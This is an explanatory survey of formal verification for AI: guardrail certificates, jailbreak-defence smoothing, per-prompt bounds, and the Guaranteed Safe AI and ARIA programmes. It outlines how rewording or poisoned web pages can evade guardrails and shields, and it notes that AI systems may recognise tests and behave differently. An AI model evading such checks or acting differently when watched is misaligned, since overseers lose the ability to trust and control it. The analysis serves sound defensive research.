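The specification can also be wrong. If a property demands too much, like property 2 of ACAS Xu, the failed proofs prompt someone to look at it again, but there is no such warning when a property demands too little. A drone that alternated between weak left and weak right turns in front of an approaching aircraft could still have a correct proof of property 3 and a genuine attestation.

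## What has been proved about language models

Researchers have some formal results about language models, but to get them they had to narrow the question, verify only part of the model or accept a weaker standard than proof. A language model takes text as input, and people mostly want to know whether it will ever write something harmful. That is harder to specify than wrong advice from ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers as input and whose errors an engineer can define in feet and radians.

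### Size, prompts and the meaning of harm

Verifiers pass bounds from layer to layer, and the bounds loosen with each layer. The winner of the 2026 competition struggled with vision transformers of fewer than 80,000 weights. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has over a thousand times as many. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies properties of single layers of GPT-2 and reports that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

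Better verifiers and hardware may help with model size, but the number of prompts is a separate problem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000²⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of prompts proportional to the total number possible. If it skips a prompt, it can't distinguish a model that is safe everywhere from one that fails only on that prompt, so it can't approve either.

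This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights. The ACAS Xu proofs covered infinitely many inputs because one linear bound can hold for every distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. But words don't lie on a scale like that, so there is no obvious range of prompts to bound.

The property P is as hard to write down as the set D. Local robustness, the usual substitute for correctness, makes little sense for text. Changing "prevent" to "cause" in "How do I prevent a gas explosion?" makes a safety question dangerous, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Anyone who wants a proof has to pick a property a computer can decide, such as the verdict of a fixed checking program, and the value of the guarantee depends on how well that property matches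 the intended one.

### Describing many prompts at once

A rule can describe an infinite set of prompts, such as all prompts without digits. A simple machine can recognise members of this set by reading one character at a time and recording only whether a digit has appeared. A machine like this, with a fixed number of states, is called a finite automaton. A weighted automaton also attaches a number to each move between states, so it can represent the probabilities of different texts.

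Suppose a weighted automaton writes text by repeatedly choosing "a" with probability 0.5, "b" with probability 0.3, or stopping with probability 0.2, and that "b" is forbidden. Let p be the probability that it ever writes "b". It either does so immediately or writes "a" and is back where it started, so

p = 0.3 + 0.5p,

which gives p = 0.6. This one equation covers infinitely many texts. Larger automata need more equations, but the method is the same.

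To use this on a language model, someone first has to build an automaton that behaves like it. Agarwal and colleagues describe how to do so for a transformer with a single attention layer. Attention combines information from earlier tokens by computing a weighted average, and they show that a program reading from left to right can compute this average by updating two stored values. The printed construction divides by the sum of the weights one time too many, but omitting the last division fixes it. They then fill in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. If the table is regular enough, linear algebra turns it into a small automaton that reproduces the outputs for every text up to a chosen length. If it is only roughly regular, they can bound the error.

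With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of two, this table would have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. With a length of 20 it would have about 10⁹⁴ rows, so building the automaton would take more work than trying every prompt. Agarwal and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a known automaton, but the number of samples again grows exponentially with the length of the text. They call this growth a fundamental bottleneck. Their paper connects transformers to a well-developed theory of verification, but they have not implemented the approach on real transformers or verified any existing language model.

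### A certificate for the last step of a guardrail

Figures for how well guardrails work, such as Llama Guard 3's detection rate, come from tests. *Beyond Red-Teaming* attempts a proof instead, by avoiding text altogether. The guardrails it examines work in two steps. A transformer turns the message into a long list of numbers, x, and a small final part, the head, turns this list into a score between 0 and 1:

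f(x) = σ(w·x + b).

Here w·x multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its output increases with its input. The guardrail flags the message if the score is above a threshold τ.

The researchers verified only the head. P is the condition f(x) > τ, and D is a region of the space of possible lists x. To choose D, they ran 10,000 messages labelled harmful through the transformer, rotated the axes to fit the resulting points, and drew a tight box around them. They applied the same rotation to the weights, so the rotation introduces no error.

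Finding the lowest score in a box takes a single calculation. Each number contributes to the sum separately, so the score is lowest when every number with a positive weight takes its lowest allowed value and every number with a negative weight takes its highest. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, this proves that the head flags every point in the box. If x₁ could go down to 0, the lowest sum would be −1 and the lowest score about 0.27, so there would be no certificate.

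The researchers trained three guardrails, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages. All the harmful messages came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 200 test messages | 90.0% | 80.0% | 98.5% |
| Threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful messages | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
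| Certificate for the box | None | None | None |
| Share of a fitted distribution above the threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |

No guardrail received a certificate, either for the single box around all 10,000 harmful messages or for the smaller boxes around clusters of similar messages. The single-box result didn't require a verifier, because at least one of the messages scores below the threshold, and running the guardrail on that message is enough to refute the property. The smaller boxes could reveal more if the clustering left out the low-scoring messages, but then the worst corner of a box might not correspond to any real message.

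The last row of the table comes from a probabilistic version of the certificate, in which the researchers fitted Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the harmful points instead of drawing a box around them. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the share above the threshold. For example, if the sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, 91 per cent of the distribution scores above 0.5.

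These percentages are exact for the fitted curves but not for actual messages. When the researchers lowered BERT's threshold to 0.13, the certified share rose to 100 per cent (rounded), yet one of the harmful messages used to fit the curves scores 0.070, which is below that threshold. The Llama guardrail flagged all 100 harmful test messages, but its certified share is only 80 per cent. The curve may fit badly, or the larger set of 10,000 messages may contain many that the guardrail misses. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above 0.80 would help to tell which.

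### Which prompts the region contains

*Beyond Red-Teaming* describes several limits of its method. The guarantees cover only the head, not the transformer in front of it. The method gives no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 messages, such as misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, privacy violations and help with self-harm. When a certificate fails, the researchers can't turn the failing point back into text.

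Even a successful certificate would not establish which prompts it covers. Anyone can check a particular prompt by running the transformer and seeing whether the resulting point falls inside the box, but they could then just read the guardrail's score. They would learn something new from the certificate only if they could show, without running each prompt, that a whole class of prompts lands in the box. That would require a proof about the transformer, which the method does not provide.

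The researchers tested their boxes on messages they had not used to draw them. Llama's box contained only 23 of 100 new harmful messages. GPT-2's contained 83, but it also contained roughly half of the 100 harmless ones (44 or 65, depending on how one reads the paper's definition of precision). A certificate for GPT-2's box would therefore have proved that the guardrail wrongly flags about half of all harmless messages like these.

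An attacker can also move a message's point out of the box by rewording the message. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of cases. This suggests that a transformer's internal numbers can shift a lot when the meaning hardly changes.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task with an exact definition of success. Each of their transformers has about 8,300 weights, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and should output the largest. They wanted to prove that a model answers correctly on at least a fraction b of all possible inputs. Unlike a theorem of the form "for every x in D, P(f(x))", this allows some wrong answers and doesn't identify them.

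There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves a model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent over 151 trained models. But the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

The researchers found a shorter proof by working out how the models solve the task. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to. Its output is therefore mostly a weighted average of contributions from the four positions. If a wrong answer scores lower than the right one in every contribution, it also scores lower in the average. So the proof needs to check only simpler sequences, made up of an input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences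 made from an input in this way, it must be right on that input too.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees only slightly less. The model gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, so the third proof treats them as a group instead of checking each one, and assumes the worst about their effect on the answer. These worst-case assumptions lower the guarantee to 70.2 per cent, although the models are just as accurate as before. A variant also replaces part of the weights with a simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and assumes the worst about whatever the pattern leaves out. It guarantees 67.5 per cent on average, and proofs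 of this kind tended to guarantee more for models that fit the pattern more closely. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, because accurate explanations give stronger guarantees and simple ones give shorter proofs.

Assuming the worst becomes much more costly in deeper networks. Let ε be the largest possible error in the description of one layer. Then the error in the next layer is at most

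K × ε + t,

where K is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error that it adds. If K is 3, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81 after four layers, even before adding any new errors. In practice, errors often partly cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical behaviour.

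*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to use this kind of calculation to automate the writing of proofs, which Gross and colleagues had to do by hand for a particular kind of model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the resulting bound is uninformative for the whole model but informative within individual layers. The researchers also trained crosscoders to concentrate each unit's activity in one feature. In one layer, keeping only that feature preserved 63 per cent of what the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary crosscoders. This concentration should make future bounds tighter. They also cite a 2025 result on networks that had learned group operations,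 a kind of algebra, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

An auditor who reads a model's features usually reads them from a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the layer it describes. To verify explanations based on these features, Ladner and Althoff calculated how far the stand-in and the layer can differ in GPT-2 when words in a sentence change to synonyms. In one early layer, the typical guaranteed maximum difference was below 1 for every number. That isn't small, because synonyms can change the model's own numbers by about as much. In later layers the maximum was larger. Special training of the stand-in for the sixth layer reduced it by about 90 per cent, but the proof could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest.

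These bounds also don't combine into a proof about the whole model. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff drew a region around the activations of particular altered sentences, because they couldn't calculate everything the earlier layers might produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly certifies statements about a neighbourhood of one input, such as that one part of the model attends to the subject of a sentence.

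### Voting over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing scales to larger models because it treats the network as a black box and accepts a small chance of error. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and takes a majority vote of the classifications. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change to the picture can overturn it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that take both pictures and text, and reports that it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input.

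Text requires a different kind of noise, so SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), guarantees on this basis rarely hold in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with at least a certain probability, based on experiments with two known types of attack. The resulting certificate is more realistic, but it covers a new attack only if that attack is at least as likely to fail when characters change.

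Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of changing them. Their system shows Llama-3 a random selection of k of the user's N tokens, repeats this many times, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes R tokens, a selection contains none of them with probability

P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

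where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 100 tokens, selections of 10 and five changed tokens, P₀ is about 0.58. Those selections vote as they did before. In the worst case, the attacker wins over all the others, about 42 per cent, so the refusal is certain to survive only if at least 92 per cent of selections originally voted for it.

Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, which can certify unsafe prompts. It requires the vote shares for refusing and complying to differ by more than 1 − 2P₀, whereas the reasoning above requires a difference of more than 2 − 2P₀. With seven changed tokens, 53 per cent of selections contain at least one, so an attacker might win the vote even if every selection had originally favoured refusal. Yet the printed condition would certify a prompt for which only 54 per cent of selections had originally favoured refusal. Anyone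 relying on these certificates should recompute them. The measured results don't depend on the condition. The success rate of one class of automated attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the system kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests.

### How a high-probability bound differs from a proof

The certificate that Cheng and colleagues call deterministic would not be a proof even with the right condition. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 tokens from 100, so the system tries only a small sample and estimates the vote. It typically allows a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimate is too favourable. More samples can reduce this chance but not eliminate it.

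At that rate, a million certifications could produce up to about 1,000 false certificates. A developer who repeats the sampling 1,000 times on a prompt that doesn't deserve a certificate has up to a 63 per cent chance of getting one, and could publish only that run. Repeating a proof doesn't help a dishonest developer, because a sound verifier never certifies a false property.

Smoothing also certifies the whole voting system, not the model inside it. The certificate would not apply to a service that used the same weights but answered after a single run.

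### Bounds on the responses to one prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by considering one prompt at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Their verifier extends the most probable unfinished response first, and a checking program judges each finished one. Suppose the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 0.65, and those that fail have 0.15. The remaining 0.20 belongs to unfinished responses, which could pass or fail, so the probability that the model's response passes is between 0.65 and 0.85. Unlike an estimate from samples, this range needs no confidence level.

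The researchers applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. One checking program looks for email addresses from a leaked collection, another looks for known patterns of insecure code, and a third uses a classifier to detect toxic text. The prompts included ordinary test requests and instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers call a prompt safe if a response to it has at least a 90 per cent chance of passing the check, and risky otherwise.

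For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the verifier certified 25 of 300 code prompts as safe and 155 as risky, and left 120 undecided. On toxicity, it certified one prompt as safe and 279 as risky. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did much better on toxicity, with 142 prompts certified as safe and 54 as risky. Even a "safe" prompt can produce a failing response one time in ten, which would be far too often for most serious harms.

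Each prompt took about two minutes only because responses were capped at 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible continuations grows very quickly with length, so the method can't yet handle a full page of instructions. It also requires the model's token probabilities, and the results apply only to one way of sampling from them.

The same method can test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer, which matters to auditors who rely on that reasoning. When two reasoning models drafted secure code in their reasoning, the final answer still had a more than 10 per cent chance of being insecure in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

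Bounds for single prompts can also support a broader statistical claim. From the 300 code prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 46 per cent of prompts in the collection they sampled from are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. The verdict on each prompt is proved, but the 46 per cent figure is a high-probability bound that applies only to this collection. Wadhwa and colleagues also list other researchers' statistical certificates for bias, risks in long conversations and how AI agents choose tools. These certificates also depend on how the researchers chose their samples, and an attacker can choose inputs differently.

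### The largest models and strongest properties

The table gives the largest model for each approach among the results described here, with the strongest property that someone established for it.

| Approach | Largest model | Strongest property | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automata | No real model; theory for one attention layer | An automaton approximates the outputs for all texts up to a stated length | Proof on paper |
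| Guardrail certificates | Llama-3.1-8B, head only | The head flags 80% of a distribution fitted to harmful messages | Exact for the fitted distribution; no box certified |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights | At least 95.3% accuracy on average, without trying every input | Proof |
| Verified stand-ins | GPT-2 and others, one layer at a time | A limit on the stand-in's error near given sentences | Proof for each layer and region |
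| Voting with hidden tokens | Llama-3 | The vote to refuse survives a stated number of changed tokens | 99.9% confidence, if the condition is corrected |
| Bounds on one prompt's responses | Llama-3.3-70B | At least 90% probability that a response of up to 32 tokens passes a fixed checker | Proof for each certified prompt |

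## Proofs about effects in the world: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The formal results about language models concern outputs, such as a token, a score or a vote to refuse. When an AI system controls something, people mostly care about its effects, for example whether the lights stay on if it runs part of an electricity grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods for proving statements about such effects. The 17 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a finished system.

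### A bound on harm, relative to a model

The proposal has three components. A world model describes the environment mathematically, including what may happen after each action the AI system takes. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) sketches how this would work for a power grid. Engineers, helped by AI, would turn requirements such as "never let the voltage drop below this level" and "always keep this many minutes of backup power" into equations. The AI system would need a proof that its actions respect these limits under all the conditions the model allows. A separate program would check the proof before deployment, and operators would keep monitoring whether the grid still matched the model.

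In the formal definition, a world model takes the current state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A single distribution is enough for a component whose failure rate is known. A set is needed where nobody can justify one probability, as with a person's next decision. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of AI system and world model, such as the probability of a blackout within a year. The verifier computes or bounds this number. If the bound p holds for every distribution in the set, the guarantee is a conditional statement:

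if the world model covers what can happen, the specified harm has a probability of at most p.

Anyone who relies on p has to add the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose a proof gives a p of 1 in 10,000, but the engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model leaves out something important. They can then claim only that the risk is below about 1 in 100, and a better proof would hardly change that.

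This doubt also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps should really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step a minute and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 87 per cent after a day and 36 per cent after a week. These are lower limits, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But nuclear plants, which Dalrymple offers as a precedent, often have to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year. For this formula to guarantee that level, the model could be wrong in at most about one minute in 5 billion.

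Nobody could show that a model of a national grid is that accurate. The paper therefore recommends running the system for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and having a simpler backup system take over if it is. The backup also has to be safe in conditions that the model doesn't cover.

### Why the proponents want more than tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers can miss failures, conditions change after deployment, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better structural theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

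The comparison with structural engineering supports using models more than it supports proof. Engineers calculate loads from a model and add a safety margin, which gives them an estimate of how likely a bridge is to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for results weaker than a proof, including bounds on probabilities and estimates that improve with more computing time. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

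| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
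| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied scenarios |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | The same search, also using internal states |
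| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

According to the paper, only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. The overall guarantee can be weak even when one component is at a high level. For example, Property 3 of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu needs no world model because it constrains the network's advice however the aircraft move. This puts it at level 5 for the world model, but proving the property doesn't establish that the aircraft will miss each other.

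Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had made a stronger claim in 2023, in a paper whose title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like a human's. They want the proofs to extend to the hardware. Every sensor, memory chip and processor would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts.

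Such hardware would help with attestation, because a chip that reliably erased its keys when tampered with would defeat some of the physical attacks that now extract them. But the proof would need a model of every way to tamper with a chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical effects that the proofs did not include.

### An emergency brake, from sensors to guarantee

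*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author, Sanjit Seshia, with the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, gives a worked example of a car with automatic emergency braking. A regulator requires the manufacturer to show, with confidence z, that the car stays at least x metres from the vehicle in front in at least y per cent of cases.

The specification is the minimum distance. The world model consists of a program that generates random traffic situations and a simulator that computes how each one develops. The verifier, ScenicProver, combines proofs, test results and assumptions about the parts of the car into one bound for the whole car.

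The car estimates the distance ahead by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The makers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate however wrong the camera's reading is. For instance, if the true distance is 30 metres and the readings are 30.4, 29.7 and 80, the median is 30.4. The median of three numbers always falls within the range of any two of them, so a proof can cover every possible camera error.

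| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar and laser are accurate in their stated conditions | Assumed from the makers' guarantees |
| The median is accurate when both guarantees apply | Proof |
| The distance is accurate in other conditions | Tests in simulation |
| The speedometer is accurate | Assumed |
| The controller brakes fully when the distance looks too short | Proof |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumed to hold with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence |
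| Together, these claims keep the car far enough away | Proof |

The proof about the median reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose both sensor guarantees apply in 80 per cent of situations, and the manufacturer can run only 1,000 full simulations. It can generate about 5,000 situations, count the 4,000 that the proof covers as passes, and simulate the rest. If none fails, the standard formula gives a probability of at least 99.86 per cent that the distance is accurate, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Without the proof, 1,000 successful simulations would establish a probability of only 99.3 per cent at the same confidence level.

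To combine two claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver uses the lower limit

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together. With 99.86 per cent for the distance and 99 per cent for the brakes, the car keeps its distance in at least 98.86 per cent of cases. The tool multiplies the confidence levels to get 99.8 per cent, but this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

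The brakes account for 1 percentage point of the remaining 1.14 per cent, so more sensor tests would barely improve the result. But Vin and colleagues assume the braking figure, on the grounds that outside tests could establish it. That would take 688 braking tests without a failure, on roads and tyres like those in use.

The bound's biggest assumption, that the simulation matches reality, is not quantified. The bound covers only situations that come from the program and develop as the simulator calculates, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The case study even replaces the camera's reading with the true distance plus a little random noise. A real camera might misjudge distances badly in heavy rain, when the laser is also unreliable, and the median could then be wrong far more often than the tests suggest. The example also contains no neural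 network, although uncertainty about neural networks is the main reason for building such a tool.

### Certifying the shield

The braking controller proof covers a safety filter, or shield, which overrides the ordinary controller when the car gets too close. The proof doesn't depend on how the ordinary controller works, so that controller could in principle be a neural network of any size.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) extends this idea to AI agents that use software tools. Its main theorem shows how to compute a bound V from records of past actions and their results, together with the shield's rules. With confidence 1 − δ, any agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state within T steps with probability at most V. The bound doesn't depend on the agent, so the operator can replace the agent with a newer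 model without recalculating V.

This avoids having to verify a language model but still relies on a world model. For each state and action, the theorem requires a set K containing every state that could follow. If an agent opens a web page that makes its tools produce a state outside K, the theorem no longer applies. Records of past behaviour can show how often known results occur, but they can't establish that nothing else is possible, especially when an attacker is looking for a new result. The shield also needs correct information about the current state. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the same point about shields in general, and adds that reasoning over longer periods can require much more computation.

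### ARIA's programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's first director, Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Advanced AI would help build a "gatekeeper", which would model the consequences of an AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme would demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped success would help persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

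Nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One project concerns flexible electricity use at the edge of the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that reinforcement learning could coordinate this use, but that grid operators cannot adopt the method because it lacks safety guarantees. Other projects deal with manufacturing medicines and designing clinical trials.

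In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. He later became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

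*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for teams that build verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them.

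Ammann cites a precedent from cybersecurity, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. World models are relatively easy to write in this field because a program's environment consists largely of its inputs and the processor it runs on. Verified software can make a power station harder to break into, but proving that an AI system can run the grid without causing a blackout is more ambitious.

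Ammann still wants to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She aims to produce convincing demonstrations before the programme ends in late 2027, and she reports no deployed AI system with a guarantee of the kind first envisaged. The programme has therefore not yet produced evidence on whether such guarantees are practical for AI that acts in the physical world. The change of plan isn't evidence that the original approach failed, because the reasons given for it are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics.

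### Does a guarantee need a complete model?

Critics of the proposal argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to deduce what will happen, and the rules for human conduct are even less complete. Even with perfect rules, a prediction needs measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to obtain. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a notable achievement, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

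Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be conservative, including everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The one behind reacts within half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second, and the one in front can slow by at most 8. The car behind travels up to 15 metres before braking and 75 while braking, and the car in front needs at least 56 to stop. A gap of 34 metres is therefore enough to prevent a collision, however hard the driver in front brakes. The model can also use a range for each starting speed and distance instead of an exact value.

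Conservative models make systems less practical. If the model allows for the car in front hitting a wall and stopping at once, the gap has to be 90 metres, and few people would buy a car that kept that distance. Leaving out the wall makes the car usable, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that kind of accident. Engineers have to make this choice for every rare event they can think of, and can't make it for the rest. The critics are therefore right that no proof can unconditionally guarantee what a physical system will do, however narrow its purpose.

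A conditional guarantee can still be valuable for a narrow system. Brakes, batteries and power lines have limits that people can measure, and much of the economic value in ARIA's original plan came from systems like these. But anyone might read a chatbot's answer and use it for anything. A world model that included everything a reader might do would include harmful uses of almost any answer, so only a system that never replies could pass. Modellers would instead have to predict how people actually behave, and they lack the rules and measurements to do that.

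The word "harm" causes a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Applying this definition requires a value for every outcome and a default for every situation. For the car, a minimum distance can replace these values and defaults. A chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice has no such substitute, and a system that optimises hard for a rough one may satisfy it while causing the harm the substitute was meant to exclude.

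The dispute over DNA synthesis machines involves two specifications. The first is that a machine never produces any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Proving this would be useful, and it needs no simulation of the human body because it only requires comparing strings of letters, although the list has to include variants that an attacker might try. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would verify a second specification, that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a stated limit. This needs a model of how molecules cause disease, and the model has to cover sequences nobody has studied. The critics' objection applies in full to the second specification but hardly at all to the first.

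The proponents also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger to humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate models of the world must then be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan and every accident. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in billions of weights, where no auditor could read it.

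### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model is far too large for verifiers, and that any conclusion reached by treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact is irrelevant.

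His point about size applies to any plan to verify a language model directly, but not to a shield, whose proof doesn't involve the model. The point about rounding is too strong as a general claim, as Murray's results for ordinary single-precision networks show, but it is a fair warning about large models in less precise formats.

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling: listing what might go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets regulators and the public see those assumptions.

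Both are right about this, and how much a proof adds depends on the system. The engineers of the emergency brake need to list threats such as rain, narrow vehicles and worn brakes before they can write a model. The proof then covers combinations of these that nobody would think to test one by one. In a power grid, where a heatwave, a failed transformer and a sudden loss of solar power may coincide, checking combinations is a large part of the work. For an AI agent with internet access, most of the difficulty is in completing the list, and a proof about an incomplete list could give people too much confidence. Threat modelling seems a better use of effort than proof for such an agent.

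Even with an accurate model, users still need to know whether the proof applies to the machine in front of them. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems and mentions that confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs might help. A hardware attestation could show which controller and shield a car is running, but a mechanic would still have to check that the brakes match their description in the model.

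### Help from AI

Proponents expect AI to do much of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions conflict. There is some evidence that AI can also help with the proofs. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the emergency brake proofs by hand, but an AI system wrote the proofs for a drone example of similar complexity in a few minutes.

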